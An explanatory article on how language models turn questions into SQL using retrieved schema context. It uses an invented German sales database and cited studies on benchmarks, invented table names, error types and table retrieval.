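# Retrieval-augmented generation for structured databases: how supplied context affects accuracy and hallucination

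## How does a language model query a database?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) for structured databases answers ordinary-language questions from stored data. A person types a question, and a search program finds relevant facts about the database. These facts are added to the prompt, the text given to a language model, which then writes a formal query. The database runs the query and returns the answer. The technique is appealing because few workers are confident with data. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), a survey of the field, cites industry figures indicating that about two in three workers worldwide have access to business intelligence tools, but only 21% are confident that they can work with data effectively.

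Current language models are fluent in SQL, the standard query language. They lack information about the particular database, so the supplied context has to provide it.

### Tables, keys and joins

A relational database keeps its data in tables. Each row is one record, and each column (or field) holds one property of every record. For example, an invented company that sells to businesses across Germany keeps three tables: `cust` for customers, `ord` for orders and `rfnd` for refunds. A few rows of each might look like this.

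`cust`

| cust_id | nm | rgn_cd |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Huber GmbH | BY |
| 2 | Petersen KG | HH |
| 3 | Lang & Sohn | BY |

`ord`

| ord_id | cust_id | ord_dt | amt_gr | sts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 | 2026-07-14 | 500 | completed |
| 102 | 2 | 2026-08-02 | 300 | completed |
| 103 | 3 | 2026-08-20 | 200 | cancelled |
| 104 | 3 | 2026-09-05 | 400 | completed |

`rfnd`

| ord_id | amt |
|---|---|
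| 104 | 50 |
| 104 | 30 |

The column names are terse, as they often are in working databases. `nm` is the customer's name, and `rgn_cd` is a region code. `ord_dt` is the order date, `amt_gr` is the order's gross amount in euros before any refund, and `sts` is the order's status.

Each customer has a different `cust_id`, so that column identifies exactly one row of `cust` and is called the table's primary key. The same column appears in `ord` as a foreign key, where it records which customer placed the order. A join uses such keys to combine rows from different tables. For order 104, joining `ord` to `cust` on `cust_id` adds the name Lang & Sohn and the region code BY, which `ord` does not contain. A database's schema is the description of all its tables, columns, data types and keys.

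An SQL query specifies which columns or totals to return (`SELECT`), from which tables (`FROM` and `JOIN`), and under which conditions (`WHERE`). For the rows above, `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ord WHERE sts = 'completed'` returns 3.

Now suppose that a manager asks, in late 2026: "What was net revenue from Bavaria in the third quarter?" Here is a correct query.

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amt_gr - COALESCE(r.refunded, 0)) AS net_revenue
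FROM ord AS o
JOIN cust AS c ON c.cust_id = o.cust_id
LEFT JOIN (
    SELECT ord_id, SUM(amt) AS refunded
    FROM rfnd
    GROUP BY ord_id
) AS r ON r.ord_id = o.ord_id
WHERE c.rgn_cd = 'BY'
  AND o.sts = 'completed'
  AND o.ord_dt >= '2026-07-01'
  AND o.ord_dt <  '2026-10-01';
```

The part in brackets adds up the refunds for each order. The rest joins customers and refunds to the orders, selects the completed Bavarian orders from July to September, and adds up their amounts minus refunds. `LEFT JOIN` keeps orders that had no refund, and `COALESCE` treats the missing refund as zero. On the sample rows, the result is 500 + 400 − 80 = 820 euros.

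Whoever writes this query needs knowledge that the question does not contain:

- The names. Orders are in `ord`, not `orders`, and the money is in `amt_gr`.
- The join path. The region is in `cust`, the amounts are in `ord` and the refunds in `rfnd`, and the route between them runs through `cust_id` and `ord_id`.
- The stored value. `rgn_cd` contains 'BY', the usual abbreviation for Bavaria (Bayern in German), and never the word "Bavaria".
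- The business rule. At this company, net revenue means completed orders less refunds.

Even the dates rest on a convention, since a company whose financial year starts in April has its third quarter from October to December.

A wrong table name produces an error message, but most of the other mistakes do not. The condition `rgn_cd = 'Bavaria'` matches no rows, so the query returns an empty result. Three other mistakes return plausible figures. A query that ignores refunds returns 900, and one that ignores both refunds and order status returns 1,100. A query that joins `rfnd` without first adding up the refunds for each order counts order 104 twice and returns 1,220.

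Real databases pose the same problems in longer queries. *BEAVER* (Chen, Wenz and colleagues, 2024), a set of questions on private data warehouses, describes a user who wants all the rooms in the "Stata building". The table of rooms identifies the building only by a key, 32, and the building's name is in another table that the finished query never uses. To connect rooms with courses, the query must match the column `FCLT_ROOM_KEY` to `MEET_PLACE`, although the schema declares no link between them. The reference query is more than 100 lines long.

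### Text-to-SQL and how researchers score it

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into an SQL query. *A Survey of Text-to-SQL in the Era of LLMs* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes how a human expert does this. The expert interprets the question, searches the schema and the data for the relevant tables, columns and values, and then writes the SQL. In the survey's example, a user asks which library customers borrowed books on "Labor Day in 2023". That is 4 September in the United States and 1 May in China, so the expert has to find out which date the user means.

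Dave and colleagues put the task formally. Given a question *q* and a schema *S*, the system outputs the most probable query:

$$\hat{Q} = \arg\max_{Q} \Pr(Q \mid q, S)$$

Liu and colleagues add another input, *K*, for any extra knowledge about the question or the database. In the Bavarian case, *S* provides the table names and perhaps the join path, but the meaning of 'BY' and the rule for net revenue have to come from *K*.

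The usual measure of success is execution accuracy: the share of questions for which the generated query returns the same result as a reference query, known as the gold query. For *N* questions, with gold results *V* and generated results *V̂*,

$$EX = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(V_n = \hat{V}_n)$$

where the indicator is 1 if the two results match and 0 if they differ. The measure accepts any wording of the SQL that gives the right result. It also accepts luck: a query that forgets refunds scores as correct if no Bavarian order happened to have one.

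Most of the research uses three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with gold answers. For one of them, *Spider*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) had 11 students write 10,181 questions on 200 databases, and used different databases for training and testing. They wanted to test little besides how well a model composes queries, so they rewrote abbreviated column names as plain words (`stu_id` became "student id") and left out questions that need outside knowledge. These choices remove most of what makes the Bavarian question hard.

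*Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIRD, a benchmark of 12,751 questions on 95 databases with 33.4 gigabytes of often untidy data. Questions that need it come with "evidence", a short human-written note that gives a formula, a definition, a synonym or the meaning of a stored value. For example, a note for a basketball database explains that "center" corresponds to `pos = C`. The researchers found that 70.1% of the questions depend on explanations of stored values.

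*Spider 2.0* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains 632 tasks drawn from enterprise use. Its databases average 744 columns, compared with 54 in BIRD and 27 in the original Spider. Its gold queries are nearly five times as long as BIRD's, and a system may have to search documentation or a project's code before writing a query. XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* page now offers three versions. Snow and Lite have 547 text-to-SQL tasks each, and the third has 68 tasks for models that work inside a data-transformation project.

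### What training can supply

A language model learns from text its developers have collected, much of it public. Spider's schemas are on the web and may well be in that text, but a company's internal schema normally is not.

*Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (Ranaldi, Ruzzetti et al., 2024) measured the effect of this difference on GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. The researchers hid a quarter of the column names in each database description and had the model fill them in. On Spider's databases it restored 33% of the names on average, and in two databases all of them. On ten comparable databases that the researchers had written themselves and kept behind a password, it restored 13%. Results varied widely between databases, so the exact gap means little, but its direction is as expected. The 13% shows that some names can be guessed, since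 a table of customers, for example, probably has a column for the name.

In a further test, Ranaldi and colleagues deleted the declared keys and the sample rows from the descriptions, which makes the join path harder to find. Accuracy stayed at about 49% on Spider's hard questions but fell from 28% to 23% on the unpublished databases. They conclude that the model was relying partly on memorized links between Spider's tables.

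A newer model may guess naming conventions better than GPT-3.5 did, but it can't learn from public text that this company uses the name `amt_gr` or subtracts refunds from completed orders. A model that lacks the real names tends to use plausible ones instead, such as `orders.total_amount`. An organisation could train a model on its own schema and retrain it whenever the schema changed, but putting the facts in the prompt is usually cheaper.

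### Retrieval-augmented generation

The term comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, who were concerned with questions about the world and not with databases. They combined a text-generating model, whose knowledge sits in its trained parameters, with a searchable store of 21 million passages from Wikipedia. Their retriever converts the question and every passage into vectors, lists of numbers that lie close together when the texts are related, and selects the few passages whose vectors best match the question's. The generator receives each selected passage *z* together with the question *x*. In the simpler of their two versions, the probability of an answer *y* is a weighted sum over the passages:

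$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x)\, p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

The first factor is the retriever's weight for the passage, and the second is the generator's probability for the answer given that passage. Human judges compared 452 pairs of quiz clues, one written with retrieval and one without, and found the retrieval version more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the plain model's version more factual in 7.1%. Replacing the store updated the system's knowledge without retraining. Lewis and colleagues trained part of the retriever jointly with the generator, whereas many current systems leave the language model unchanged and paste the retrieved text into its prompt.

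Applied to a database, the process runs roughly as follows.

1. Index. Before any question arrives, the system collects table descriptions, notes, definitions and old queries, and stores each entry in searchable form.
2. Retrieve. The manager's question comes in, and the search returns the entries closest to it: the descriptions of `cust`, `ord` and `rfnd`, say, and a definition of net revenue.
3. Build the prompt. The system puts these entries, the question and some instructions into one text.
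4. Generate. The model writes the SQL.
5. Execute. The database runs the query and returns either a result or an error message.
6. Correct. If there is an error, or a suspiciously empty result, the system sends it back to the model for another attempt. A wrong but plausible total gives this step nothing to work on.

In *DBRAG*, Ampofo, Kubo and Difallah (2026) built a system of this type with two indexes, one of tables and one of individual rows. Each entry in the table index contains a table's name, its schema and a few random rows. Given a question, the system retrieves the 50 closest tables and uses the row index to add the two rows from each table that are most similar to the question. A language model then chooses five tables and writes operations in code that run over the full tables, so the prompt stays short however large the data.

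The entries in the store can be of several kinds.

| Kind of context | What it might contain for the Bavarian question |
|---|---|
| Schema | `ord.cust_id` refers to `cust.cust_id` |
| Column descriptions | `amt_gr` is the gross order amount in euros, before refunds |
| Sample values and statistics | `rgn_cd` has 16 distinct values, among them BY and HH |
| Definitions | Net revenue is completed orders less refunds |
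| Past queries | A vetted query for Hamburg's net revenue last quarter |
| Technical documentation | How this database product handles dates |

The system in *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* (2025) gives the model statistics on every column, which help it match the words of a question to stored values. Definitions matter most when a question depends on internal metrics, reporting conventions or organisational rules, which *EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls private business knowledge. Some organisations maintain these definitions as a semantic layer, which ties each business term to an exact calculation. A context bank contains these definitions along with vetted queries and notes on the domain.

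### Querying the data or reading it

So far, the system has retrieved knowledge in order to write a query. It could instead treat the database as Lewis and colleagues treated Wikipedia: convert every row to text, find the rows most similar to the question and let the model answer from them. This works well enough for "What is the status of order 104?" but not for the Bavarian total. If 40,000 orders qualify and the search returns ten, the model can add up only ten. *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (2026) points out that, in general, when far more items match than are retrieved, most of them never reach the model. Retrieving many more brings in irrelevant text and soon exceeds the model's input limit.

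*Text2SQL is Not Enough* (Biswal, Patel and colleagues, 2024) tested row retrieval on questions adapted from BIRD, using the open model Llama 3.1 70B. With ten retrieved rows in the prompt, the model answered none of the scored questions correctly. Generated SQL was no more than 20% accurate on any type of question, because the researchers chose questions that need judgement or outside knowledge, such as which three comments on a post are the most sarcastic. Pipelines that experts wrote by hand, combining database operations with model calls on individual rows, reached 55%. SQL alone is not enough for questions about tone or opinion, because the database has no column for them.

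Zhang, Maekawa and Bhutani (2025), in *Same Content, Different Representations*, made a more direct comparison by giving the model the whole table. On tables of 100 rows or more that still fitted in the prompt, writing SQL gave 62.9% accuracy, against 28.9% for GPT-4o reading the table. They also rewrote some columns as sentences in a single text column, without changing the content. Across their whole test, the SQL methods then lost 30 to 45 percentage points, while the models that read the tables lost less than four. A query is exact only for values that have their own columns. When some of the information is in prose, a query can first narrow a large collection to a few documents, which the model then reads. *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* includes a mode that works this way.

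Models newer than GPT-4o reason at length before they answer, which helps up to a point. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) reports on models counting items scattered through a passage. Without written reasoning, median accuracy in short passages fell from 100% for three items to 30% for ten and zero for twenty. Reasoning added between 28 and 63 percentage points on average, depending on the model, but accuracy still declined as the text grew longer because errors accumulate over repeated steps. If each of *N* steps fails independently with probability *γ*, the chance of a correct count is about (1 − *γ*)^*N*. At an error rate of 1% per step, that is 37% for 100 rows and under 1% for 500, whereas a database adds up 40,000 rows without this loss of accuracy.

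Wang, Gan and Qi (2026), in *TableRoute*, found a similar decline when models read whole tables, steepest for questions that need aggregation or arithmetic. Once a table exceeds the model's input limit, the only option is to run a program over it. The program can do the arithmetic correctly but still use the wrong columns or values. Wang and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers on tables over this limit and found that in 52% of them, the method had linked the question to the wrong column or value.

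## Why do models invent tables and fields, and does showing them the schema stop it?

Models invent tables and fields because they can write a fluent query without any information about the database, filling the gaps with names that are common elsewhere. Putting the schema in the prompt removes most of the invented names. It improves the accuracy of the answers much less, because a query can use only real names and still calculate the wrong thing.

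### What a model writes without a schema

Suppose that the question about Bavarian net revenue reaches a model with no description of the company's database. The model might write this:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.net_revenue)
FROM orders AS o
JOIN customers AS c ON c.id = o.customer_id
WHERE c.state = 'Bavaria'
  AND o.order_date >= '2026-07-01'
  AND o.order_date <  '2026-10-01';
```

This would be a reasonable query on many databases, but it fails on this one. The company's tables are `cust`, `ord` and `rfnd`, and none of them has a column called `net_revenue` or `state`.

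A schema hallucination is a reference in a query to a table or column that the database does not contain. A program can find such references by comparing the query with the catalogue, the database's own list of its tables and columns. Let refs(*Q*) be the set of tables and table-column pairs that a query *Q* mentions, and let *C* be the set in the catalogue. The hallucinated references are those in the first set but not in the second:

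$$H(Q) = \mathrm{refs}(Q) \setminus C$$

The query above mentions two tables and five columns, and all seven are in *H*. The definition uses pairs because a query can put a real column name with the wrong table. For example, `ord.rgn_cd` causes a database error because the region code is in `cust`.

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)*, use a similar definition that also includes functions the database product does not support. They also calculate the share of a query's column references that are invalid, which here is 100%. A single invalid reference is normally enough to stop a query from running, so whether *H* is empty matters most in practice.

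The formula for text-to-SQL, which takes a question *q* and a schema *S*, helps to explain why the model chooses these names. Without *S*, the model's guess is in effect an average over all the databases that might lie behind the question:

$$\Pr(Q \mid q) = \sum_{S} \Pr(S \mid q)\,\Pr(Q \mid q, S)$$

A name scores highly in this sum if it occurs in many plausible schemas, and a table of orders is more often called `orders` than `ord`. The question's wording also matters, since "net revenue" makes `net_revenue` a likely column. The sum is an idealisation, because a model does not go through schemas one by one, but it shows why invented names look sensible. Nothing in the finished query distinguishes a guessed name from one supplied in the prompt.

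Mishra and colleagues measured how often such guesses fail by putting 500 questions about an Oracle database to GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The database had the eight tables of TPC-H, a standard benchmark for database performance. When the prompt contained only the question, 12 of the model's 500 queries ran, all for questions that happened to name a table, and 11 returned the right result.

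The researchers then examined 50 of the failed queries by hand. In 41, the model had invented a table or column, such as a table called `ORDERS_SUMMARY`. Seven attached a real column to the wrong table, and two used syntax from another database product. Mishra and colleagues think the invented names came from naming conventions the model learned in training. This sample is not enough to prove that, but the explanation fits the earlier finding by Ranaldi and colleagues that GPT-3.5 could restore some hidden column names in databases it had never seen.

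TPC-H is public and widely used, so its real column names, such as `O_ORDERDATE`, may well have been in GPT-4o-mini's training data. But the question did not mention TPC-H, and even a model that has learned a schema cannot use it unless something in the prompt indicates which database it is querying.

### What changes when the schema is in the prompt

When the prompt includes the schema, the model can copy table and field names instead of guessing them. Mishra and colleagues repeated their test with a short hand-written description of the tables in the prompt. This time 475 of the 500 queries ran, and 310 (62.0%) returned the right result.

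Schlippe, Martin and Marketsmüller (2026), in *RAG Strategies for Natural Language-Based SQL Query and REST API Call Generation*, made the same comparison using retrieval and a newer model, GPT-5. They built a test database of 22 tables from the public specifications of SAP's banking software and wrote 346 questions for it. Their standard set-up stores each table's description as one passage and retrieves the five passages closest to the question.

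They scored the queries in three ways:

- Component match compares the query with a reference query clause by clause and gives partial credit.
- Mock execution is the share of queries that run on the test database, whether or not the result is right.
- Exact match requires every clause to agree with the reference query.

| Documents in the prompt | Component match | Mock execution | Exact match |
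|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.51% | 0% | 0% |
| Five retrieved passages | 78.34% | 71.97% | 14.45% |

The first row shows that GPT-5 could write SQL but did not have the names of the tables and fields. Without documents, it produced more than half of the expected components, but none of its 346 queries ran.

The true accuracy in the second row lies somewhere between 14% and 72%, because exact match can reject a correct query that differs from the reference, while mock execution counts any query that runs as correct. GPT-5 also drafted the questions and reference queries, although three reviewers checked them and removed any that at least one reviewer rejected.

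More than a quarter of the queries still failed to run even when the model had retrieved documents, possibly because the five passages sometimes left out a table the question needed. Schlippe and colleagues did not measure this, so their test cannot separate search failures from model failures.

They tested the effect of other material in the store by adding 174 passages on the software's APIs (the interfaces through which other programs send it commands) to the 44 on tables and business terms. With the standard search, mock execution fell slightly, to 69.08%, and exact match fell from 14.45% to 11.56%. The search returns five passages whatever they are about, so a passage on an API probably replaced a useful table description in some prompts.

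Asking GPT-5 to discard irrelevant passages did not help, and exact match in that set-up fell from 15.61% to 10.98%. A third set-up, which broke the question into parts and searched several times, scored 15.32%, close to its 15.61% without the API documents. However, it also made more calls to the model, so the comparison is not equal. Having some relevant schema mattered far more than how the system searched for it. Even in the worst of these conditions, two-thirds of the queries ran, compared with none when the prompt had no documents.

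### Which errors the database catches

Schema hallucination is only one way for a query to go wrong. *Before Generation, Align it!* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2024) divides language models' mistakes into two groups by the step at which they arise. Schema-based errors occur when the model matches the words of the question to tables, columns and stored values, and logic-based errors occur when it builds a query from them. Each group has three types. The examples below come from the study, and the last column adds what a database would normally do with the query.

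| Type | Question | Mistake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Schema-based* | | | |
| Schema contradiction | Into what language is a set of cards translated? | Looks for `language` in the table of sets, when it is in the table of translations | Error message |
| Attribute overanalysis | Which player is the tallest? | Returns the player's height as well as the name | Runs, with an extra column |
| Value misrepresentation | What is the race of the blue-haired male superhero? | Searches for 'blue' and 'M', when the stored values are 'Blue' and 'Male' | Runs, usually with an empty result |
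| *Logic-based* | | | |
| Join redundancy | What type of bond is in the compound that contains tellurium? | Joins a table that the question does not need | Runs, and may still be right |
| Clause abuse | Which is the most valuable post that user 14 voted on? | Adds an unnecessary `GROUP BY` | Runs, and may still be right |
| Mathematical delusion | What percentage of the amounts received from members were 50? | Calls a function `DIVIDE`, which does not exist | Error message |

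Qu and colleagues call all six types hallucinations, but only schema contradiction involves a reference to a table or column that is missing from the catalogue, and even in their example the column exists elsewhere. They found attribute overanalysis more common (49%, against 30% for schema contradiction). The shares add up to 160%, presumably because one query can contain several mistakes. A method that reduces hallucination in this broad sense may therefore do little to reduce invented names.

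Whether the database rejects the query matters more to the user, and *TAHOE* (2026) sorts errors on this basis. In one of its examples, the database rejects a query because a name lacks quotation marks. In another, the query runs but returns only one row, although the user wanted all the tied results. The system can use the error message to correct the missing quotation marks, but finding the missing rows requires a known correct result or a person to check the query.

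In *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors*, Shen, Wan and colleagues (2025) examined by hand 4,602 wrong queries from four systems that used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o on the Spider and BIRD benchmarks. Schema errors caused 81.2% of the failures to run, and faulty syntax caused the rest. But most of the mistakes did not stop a query from running. On BIRD, an expert could recognise only 26.0% of all errors without reading the question, including some in queries that still run, such as a search for a value that the column never contains.

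A few invented references also run without an error. Shen and colleagues found two ways this happens in SQLite, the database software that both benchmarks use. In one, a query puts a nonexistent column name in double quotation marks, and SQLite can treat the name as text. If a SQLite copy of the company's database permits this, `SELECT SUM("net_revenue") FROM ord` returns zero, because text without digits counts as zero in a sum.

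The other way involves a query inside another query. Suppose that the manager asks which customers have had a refund, and the model writes this:

```sql
SELECT nm FROM cust
WHERE cust_id IN (SELECT cust_id FROM rfnd);
```

The table `rfnd` has no `cust_id` column, but SQL allows an inner query to use columns from the outer one, so the database takes `cust_id` from `cust`. The query then compares each customer's number with itself. Because that condition is always true, it lists all three customers, although only Lang & Sohn had a refund. This is a normal rule of SQL, so other database products behave the same way. A check that looks for each column name anywhere in the database would miss the mistake. To catch it, a check has to work out which table the inner query was supposed to use.

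### Why real names still give wrong answers

Checking a query for invented names requires only the query and the database catalogue, but checking whether it is correct also requires the user's question. A schema rules out queries that cannot run, but most of the very large number that can run answer a different question from the one the user asked.

In *Schema-First Retrieval*, Agrawal and Indukuri (2026) tested a system that retrieves past queries and descriptions of tables, columns, business metrics and known joins. They compared it on 96 BIRD questions with a baseline that had the full schema in its prompt. Both used the same model and instructions.

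| | Full schema | Retrieved entries | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries that failed to run | 15 (15.6%) | 6 (6.2%) | 0.035 |
| Correct results | 33 (34.4%) | 35 (36.5%) | 0.69 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two versions were equally good. By the usual standard of 0.05, the fall in errors is unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise in accuracy could easily be. Nine more queries ran, but only two more were right, so the share of running queries that gave a correct result fell from 41% to 39%.

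Six of the nine failures that disappeared came from missing quotation marks, not hallucination. For a question about schools in Amador County, the model given the full schema wrote `County Name = 'Amador'`. That column exists, but a name that contains a space needs quotation marks. The retrieved entries printed such names already quoted, and the model copied them. Agrawal and Indukuri acknowledge that an instruction to quote these names would have fixed the same six failures in the baseline, leaving it with about nine errors, compared with six for retrieval.

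Two more of the nine involved real columns attached to the wrong table. In each version, one query failed because a column did not exist. The full schema had already eliminated almost all invented names, so better retrieval could remove few more. The BIRD databases in this test have only 3 to 13 tables, and the two kinds of prompt were about equally long. The result could be different for a database with thousands of tables, whose schema does not fit in the prompt.

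Other tests also find few invented names once the model has the schema. One of the systems that Shen and colleagues studied, MAC-SQL, ran on the same BIRD questions with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o:

| Errors in MAC-SQL's queries on BIRD | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Invented table or column | 8 | 2 |
| Real column, wrong table | 70 | 13 |
| All schema errors | 79 | 15 |
| Misread question or schema, query runs | 304 | 156 |
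| All errors | 786 | 448 |

Misplaced columns greatly outnumber invented ones here, whereas the sample from the Oracle test without a schema had 41 invented names and 7 misplaced columns. The comparison is rough because the models and databases differ, but the difference is what one would expect if the schema supplies the names and the model still has to keep track of which table each column belongs to.

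The stronger model made 81% fewer schema errors but only 49% fewer errors of interpretation. So as models improve, a larger share of the remaining mistakes produce no database error. On Spider's simpler databases, neither of the two systems tested with GPT-4o made any schema errors.

Larger databases leave more room for invalid references, although these are still a minority of the errors. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *DRL*, wrote 1,000 questions on six business databases, the largest with 177 tables, and put the relevant part of the schema in the prompt. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all answered between 52% and 53% correctly. Of GPT-4o's 471 failures, 47 involved an invalid column and 254 a wrong condition or a misread question. The task was difficult partly because names such as `status` and `amount` appear in at least seven unrelated tables of each database.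 A query that uses the wrong `status` column still runs, because that column exists.

Some of these errors are failures of reasoning. In the Oracle test, Mishra and colleagues also tried a complete system that selected tables, checked every column reference against the catalogue and sent invalid ones back to the model. Only 13 of its 500 queries failed to run, but another 174 ran and returned the wrong result. The system answered 96% of the simple questions correctly and 40.7% of the complex ones. The researchers estimated that most of the 174 grouped or totalled the data at the wrong level, and that others joined tables wrongly or dropped a condition. When the system prompted GPT-4o-mini to try again with a notice that its results were wrong, the model corrected none of them.

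Qu and colleagues argue that models make these errors when a step looks unlike the tasks they were trained on. Listing the columns relevant to a question is such a step, whereas writing SQL is familiar from training. They therefore had GPT-4 write a rough query first and took the tables and columns from that draft. The model then planned the final query as a series of data-analysis steps. Accuracy on BIRD rose from 46.35% to 56.19%. The gain shows that the form of the task matters, but it doesn't establish that unfamiliarity caused the errors, because the extra steps also gave the model more opportunity to work out the answer.

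Other errors arise because the schema lacks necessary information that better reasoning would not supply. In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) gave three of the strongest models of spring 2026 the complete schema of a 25-table retail database in the prompt and asked each one 99 questions. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 50.5% correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 46.5% and GPT-5.4 45.5%.

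Typical wrong queries used real tables and columns and ran without an error. One table records each product's daily stock in each store. The models often added up all the days, which gave totals about a thousand times too large. In questions about "last quarter", they counted back from the current date and got an empty result, because the data ends in December 2009. When a question mentioned "sales" without naming a channel, they chose the wrong one of two sales tables. The schema lists both tables but does not record which one the company means by "sales".

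Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, a company that sells software for maintaining business definitions, so they have an interest in showing that a schema is not enough. They described these failures without counting them, and looked mainly at questions that the models answered correctly once given a document of such definitions. Their examples show what recent models get wrong, but not how often those models still invent a name.

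### Earlier questions in the prompt

A conversation adds another kind of context when the system keeps the earlier questions and queries in the prompt. People often approach a question in stages. The manager might first ask for all orders from Bavaria, then for the completed ones in the third quarter, and finally for their net revenue.

Moore, Verma and Dutt (2026), in *Tracing Recurrent and Emergent Hallucination Patterns in Decomposed Text-to-SQL Generation*, tested whether it helps to include earlier questions and the model's own earlier queries in the prompt. They took 500 questions from a smaller version of BIRD and broke each reference query into simpler queries that could run on their own. GPT-4o-mini wrote a question for each simpler query, producing 1,384 question-query pairs. Five models then answered the questions once with this history and once without it.

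A program labelled the errors at every step, using the six types of Qu and colleagues. For each type, the researchers calculated two probabilities:

$$\text{recurrence} = \Pr(\text{in the final query} \mid \text{in an earlier query})$$

$$\text{emergence} = \Pr(\text{in the final query} \mid \text{in no earlier query})$$

With the history in the prompt, emergence was lower and recurrence was higher for most combinations of model and error type. A likely reason is that models imitate what is already in the prompt, though Moore and colleagues did not test this explanation. The manager's later queries can copy a correct condition from the first query, such as `rgn_cd = 'BY'`, or an incorrect one, such as `rgn_cd = 'Bavaria'`.

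The two effects roughly cancelled out in the accuracy of the final queries:

| Model | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.0% | 36.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.8% | 39.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 38.0% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 42.8% | 40.0% |
| Mean | 38.28% | 37.56% |

The mean fell by 0.72 percentage points, or fewer than four questions in 500. Two models improved and three got worse, so the results do not show that history generally helps or harms. All five models are several generations old, and newer ones may be better at detecting a mistake in an earlier query.

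The error labels are less reliable than the accuracy figures. The program compared each query with the reference and counted many differences as errors, even if they did not change the result. For example, it counted an extra `ORDER BY` as clause abuse. A model that sees its earlier queries may repeat their style, and the program would then record a harmless habit as a recurring error. Moore and colleagues suggest that a system could keep only earlier queries that have passed a check, but they have not tried it.

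## How does a system find the right tables among thousands?

A system finds tables much as a search engine finds web pages. It stores a short text about each table or column and returns the texts that best match the question. This usually finds some of the tables a question needs, but it often misses one, and missing even one normally makes a correct query impossible. More elaborate methods follow the links between tables, use names a model has made up as search terms, or let a model search several times.

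A large schema may not fit in the prompt whole. *RASL*, by Eben, Ahmad and Lau, describes a typical company catalogue as 10,000 tables with an average of 50 columns each. In the paper's tests, a column name took up about three tokens (the word fragments that models read), so the column names alone would take up about 1.5 million.

Finding the right tables helps a lot but doesn't solve the whole problem. *NIFT-SQL* (Rao and Gopinath, 2026) cites a test on the BEAVER benchmark in which hints listed the necessary tables, join keys and columns. The hints raised one system's accuracy from 9.5% to 18.9%, averaged over seven models.

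### Matching a question to a schema

Before any question arrives, the system writes a short document for each table or column. Rao and Gopinath, who work at the software company SAP, use only names and declared keys, because fuller descriptions are often missing or unreliable. Their document for the customer table would look like this:

`cust: cust_id, nm, rgn_cd`

A fuller document for one column might be:

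`cust.rgn_cd: code of the customer's German state, e.g. BY for Bavaria`

When the manager asks about net revenue from Bavaria, the system scores every document against the question. BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, adds points for each word that the question and the document share. Rare words add more points than common ones, and a match in a short document adds more than one in a long document.

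Embedding search compares meanings instead, using vectors as Lewis and colleagues did. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\cos(q, d) = \frac{\mathbf{e}_q \cdot \mathbf{e}_d}{\lVert \mathbf{e}_q \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{e}_d \rVert}$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_q$ is the question's vector and $\mathbf{e}_d$ is the document's. The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

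The short document for `cust` has no word in common with the question, so its BM25 score is zero. Adding sample values doesn't help, because 'BY' doesn't match "Bavaria", and a search engine that ignores common words may discard it as the English word "by". An embedding model may place "Bavaria" near "region", but it must also link `rgn_cd` to "region code". Even then, the question is just as close to the region column of a supplier or warehouse table. The fuller document contains the word "Bavaria", so even BM25 can find it, and a good description matters more here than the search method.

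Embedding search usually does better than BM25, a keyword search method, when both search the same texts. In tests by Agrawal and Indukuri, embedding search found 82.8% of the necessary tables in its first five results, while BM25 found 50.0%. Many systems combine the two. Rao and Gopinath rescale both scores to between 0 and 1, then weight the embedding score 0.6 and the BM25 score 0.4.

The system must also decide how many results to keep. A fixed number is too many for simple questions and too few for complex ones. *Adaptive-Elbow Graph Traversal for Schema Retrieval in Text-to-SQL* (Picariello, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) sorts the scores from high to low and cuts the list where the scores level off. On the paper's larger collections, of 74 and 546 tables, this roughly doubled the share of relevant tables in the results while still finding as many of the necessary ones.

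### How well search works on its own

In July 2026, researchers at Northwestern University and the data-warehouse company Snowflake published *Finding the Right Tables and Columns* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark for this step. They converted five text-to-SQL datasets into search tasks: Spider, BIRD, BEAVER, and a smaller and a larger version of LiveSQLBench. The larger version has 971 tables and 17,708 columns. The main measure is recall@10, the share of the necessary tables or columns that appear in the first ten results.

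| Search method | Average of nine tests | LiveSQLBench-Large, tables | LiveSQLBench-Large, columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 47.7% | 31.3% | 5.5% |
| Arctic-Embed-M (305 million parameters) | 60.4% | 59.1% | 20.5% |
| Arctic-Embed-M, adapted | 75.6% | 74.1% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B (4 billion) | 78.4% | 75.8% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (8 billion) | 77.8% | 69.5% | 36.2% |

Off-the-shelf embedding models found most of the tables but few of the columns in the large schemas. A major reason is that 71% of the columns needed to answer the questions have abbreviations or codes for names, such as `mtbfh` for mean time between failures.

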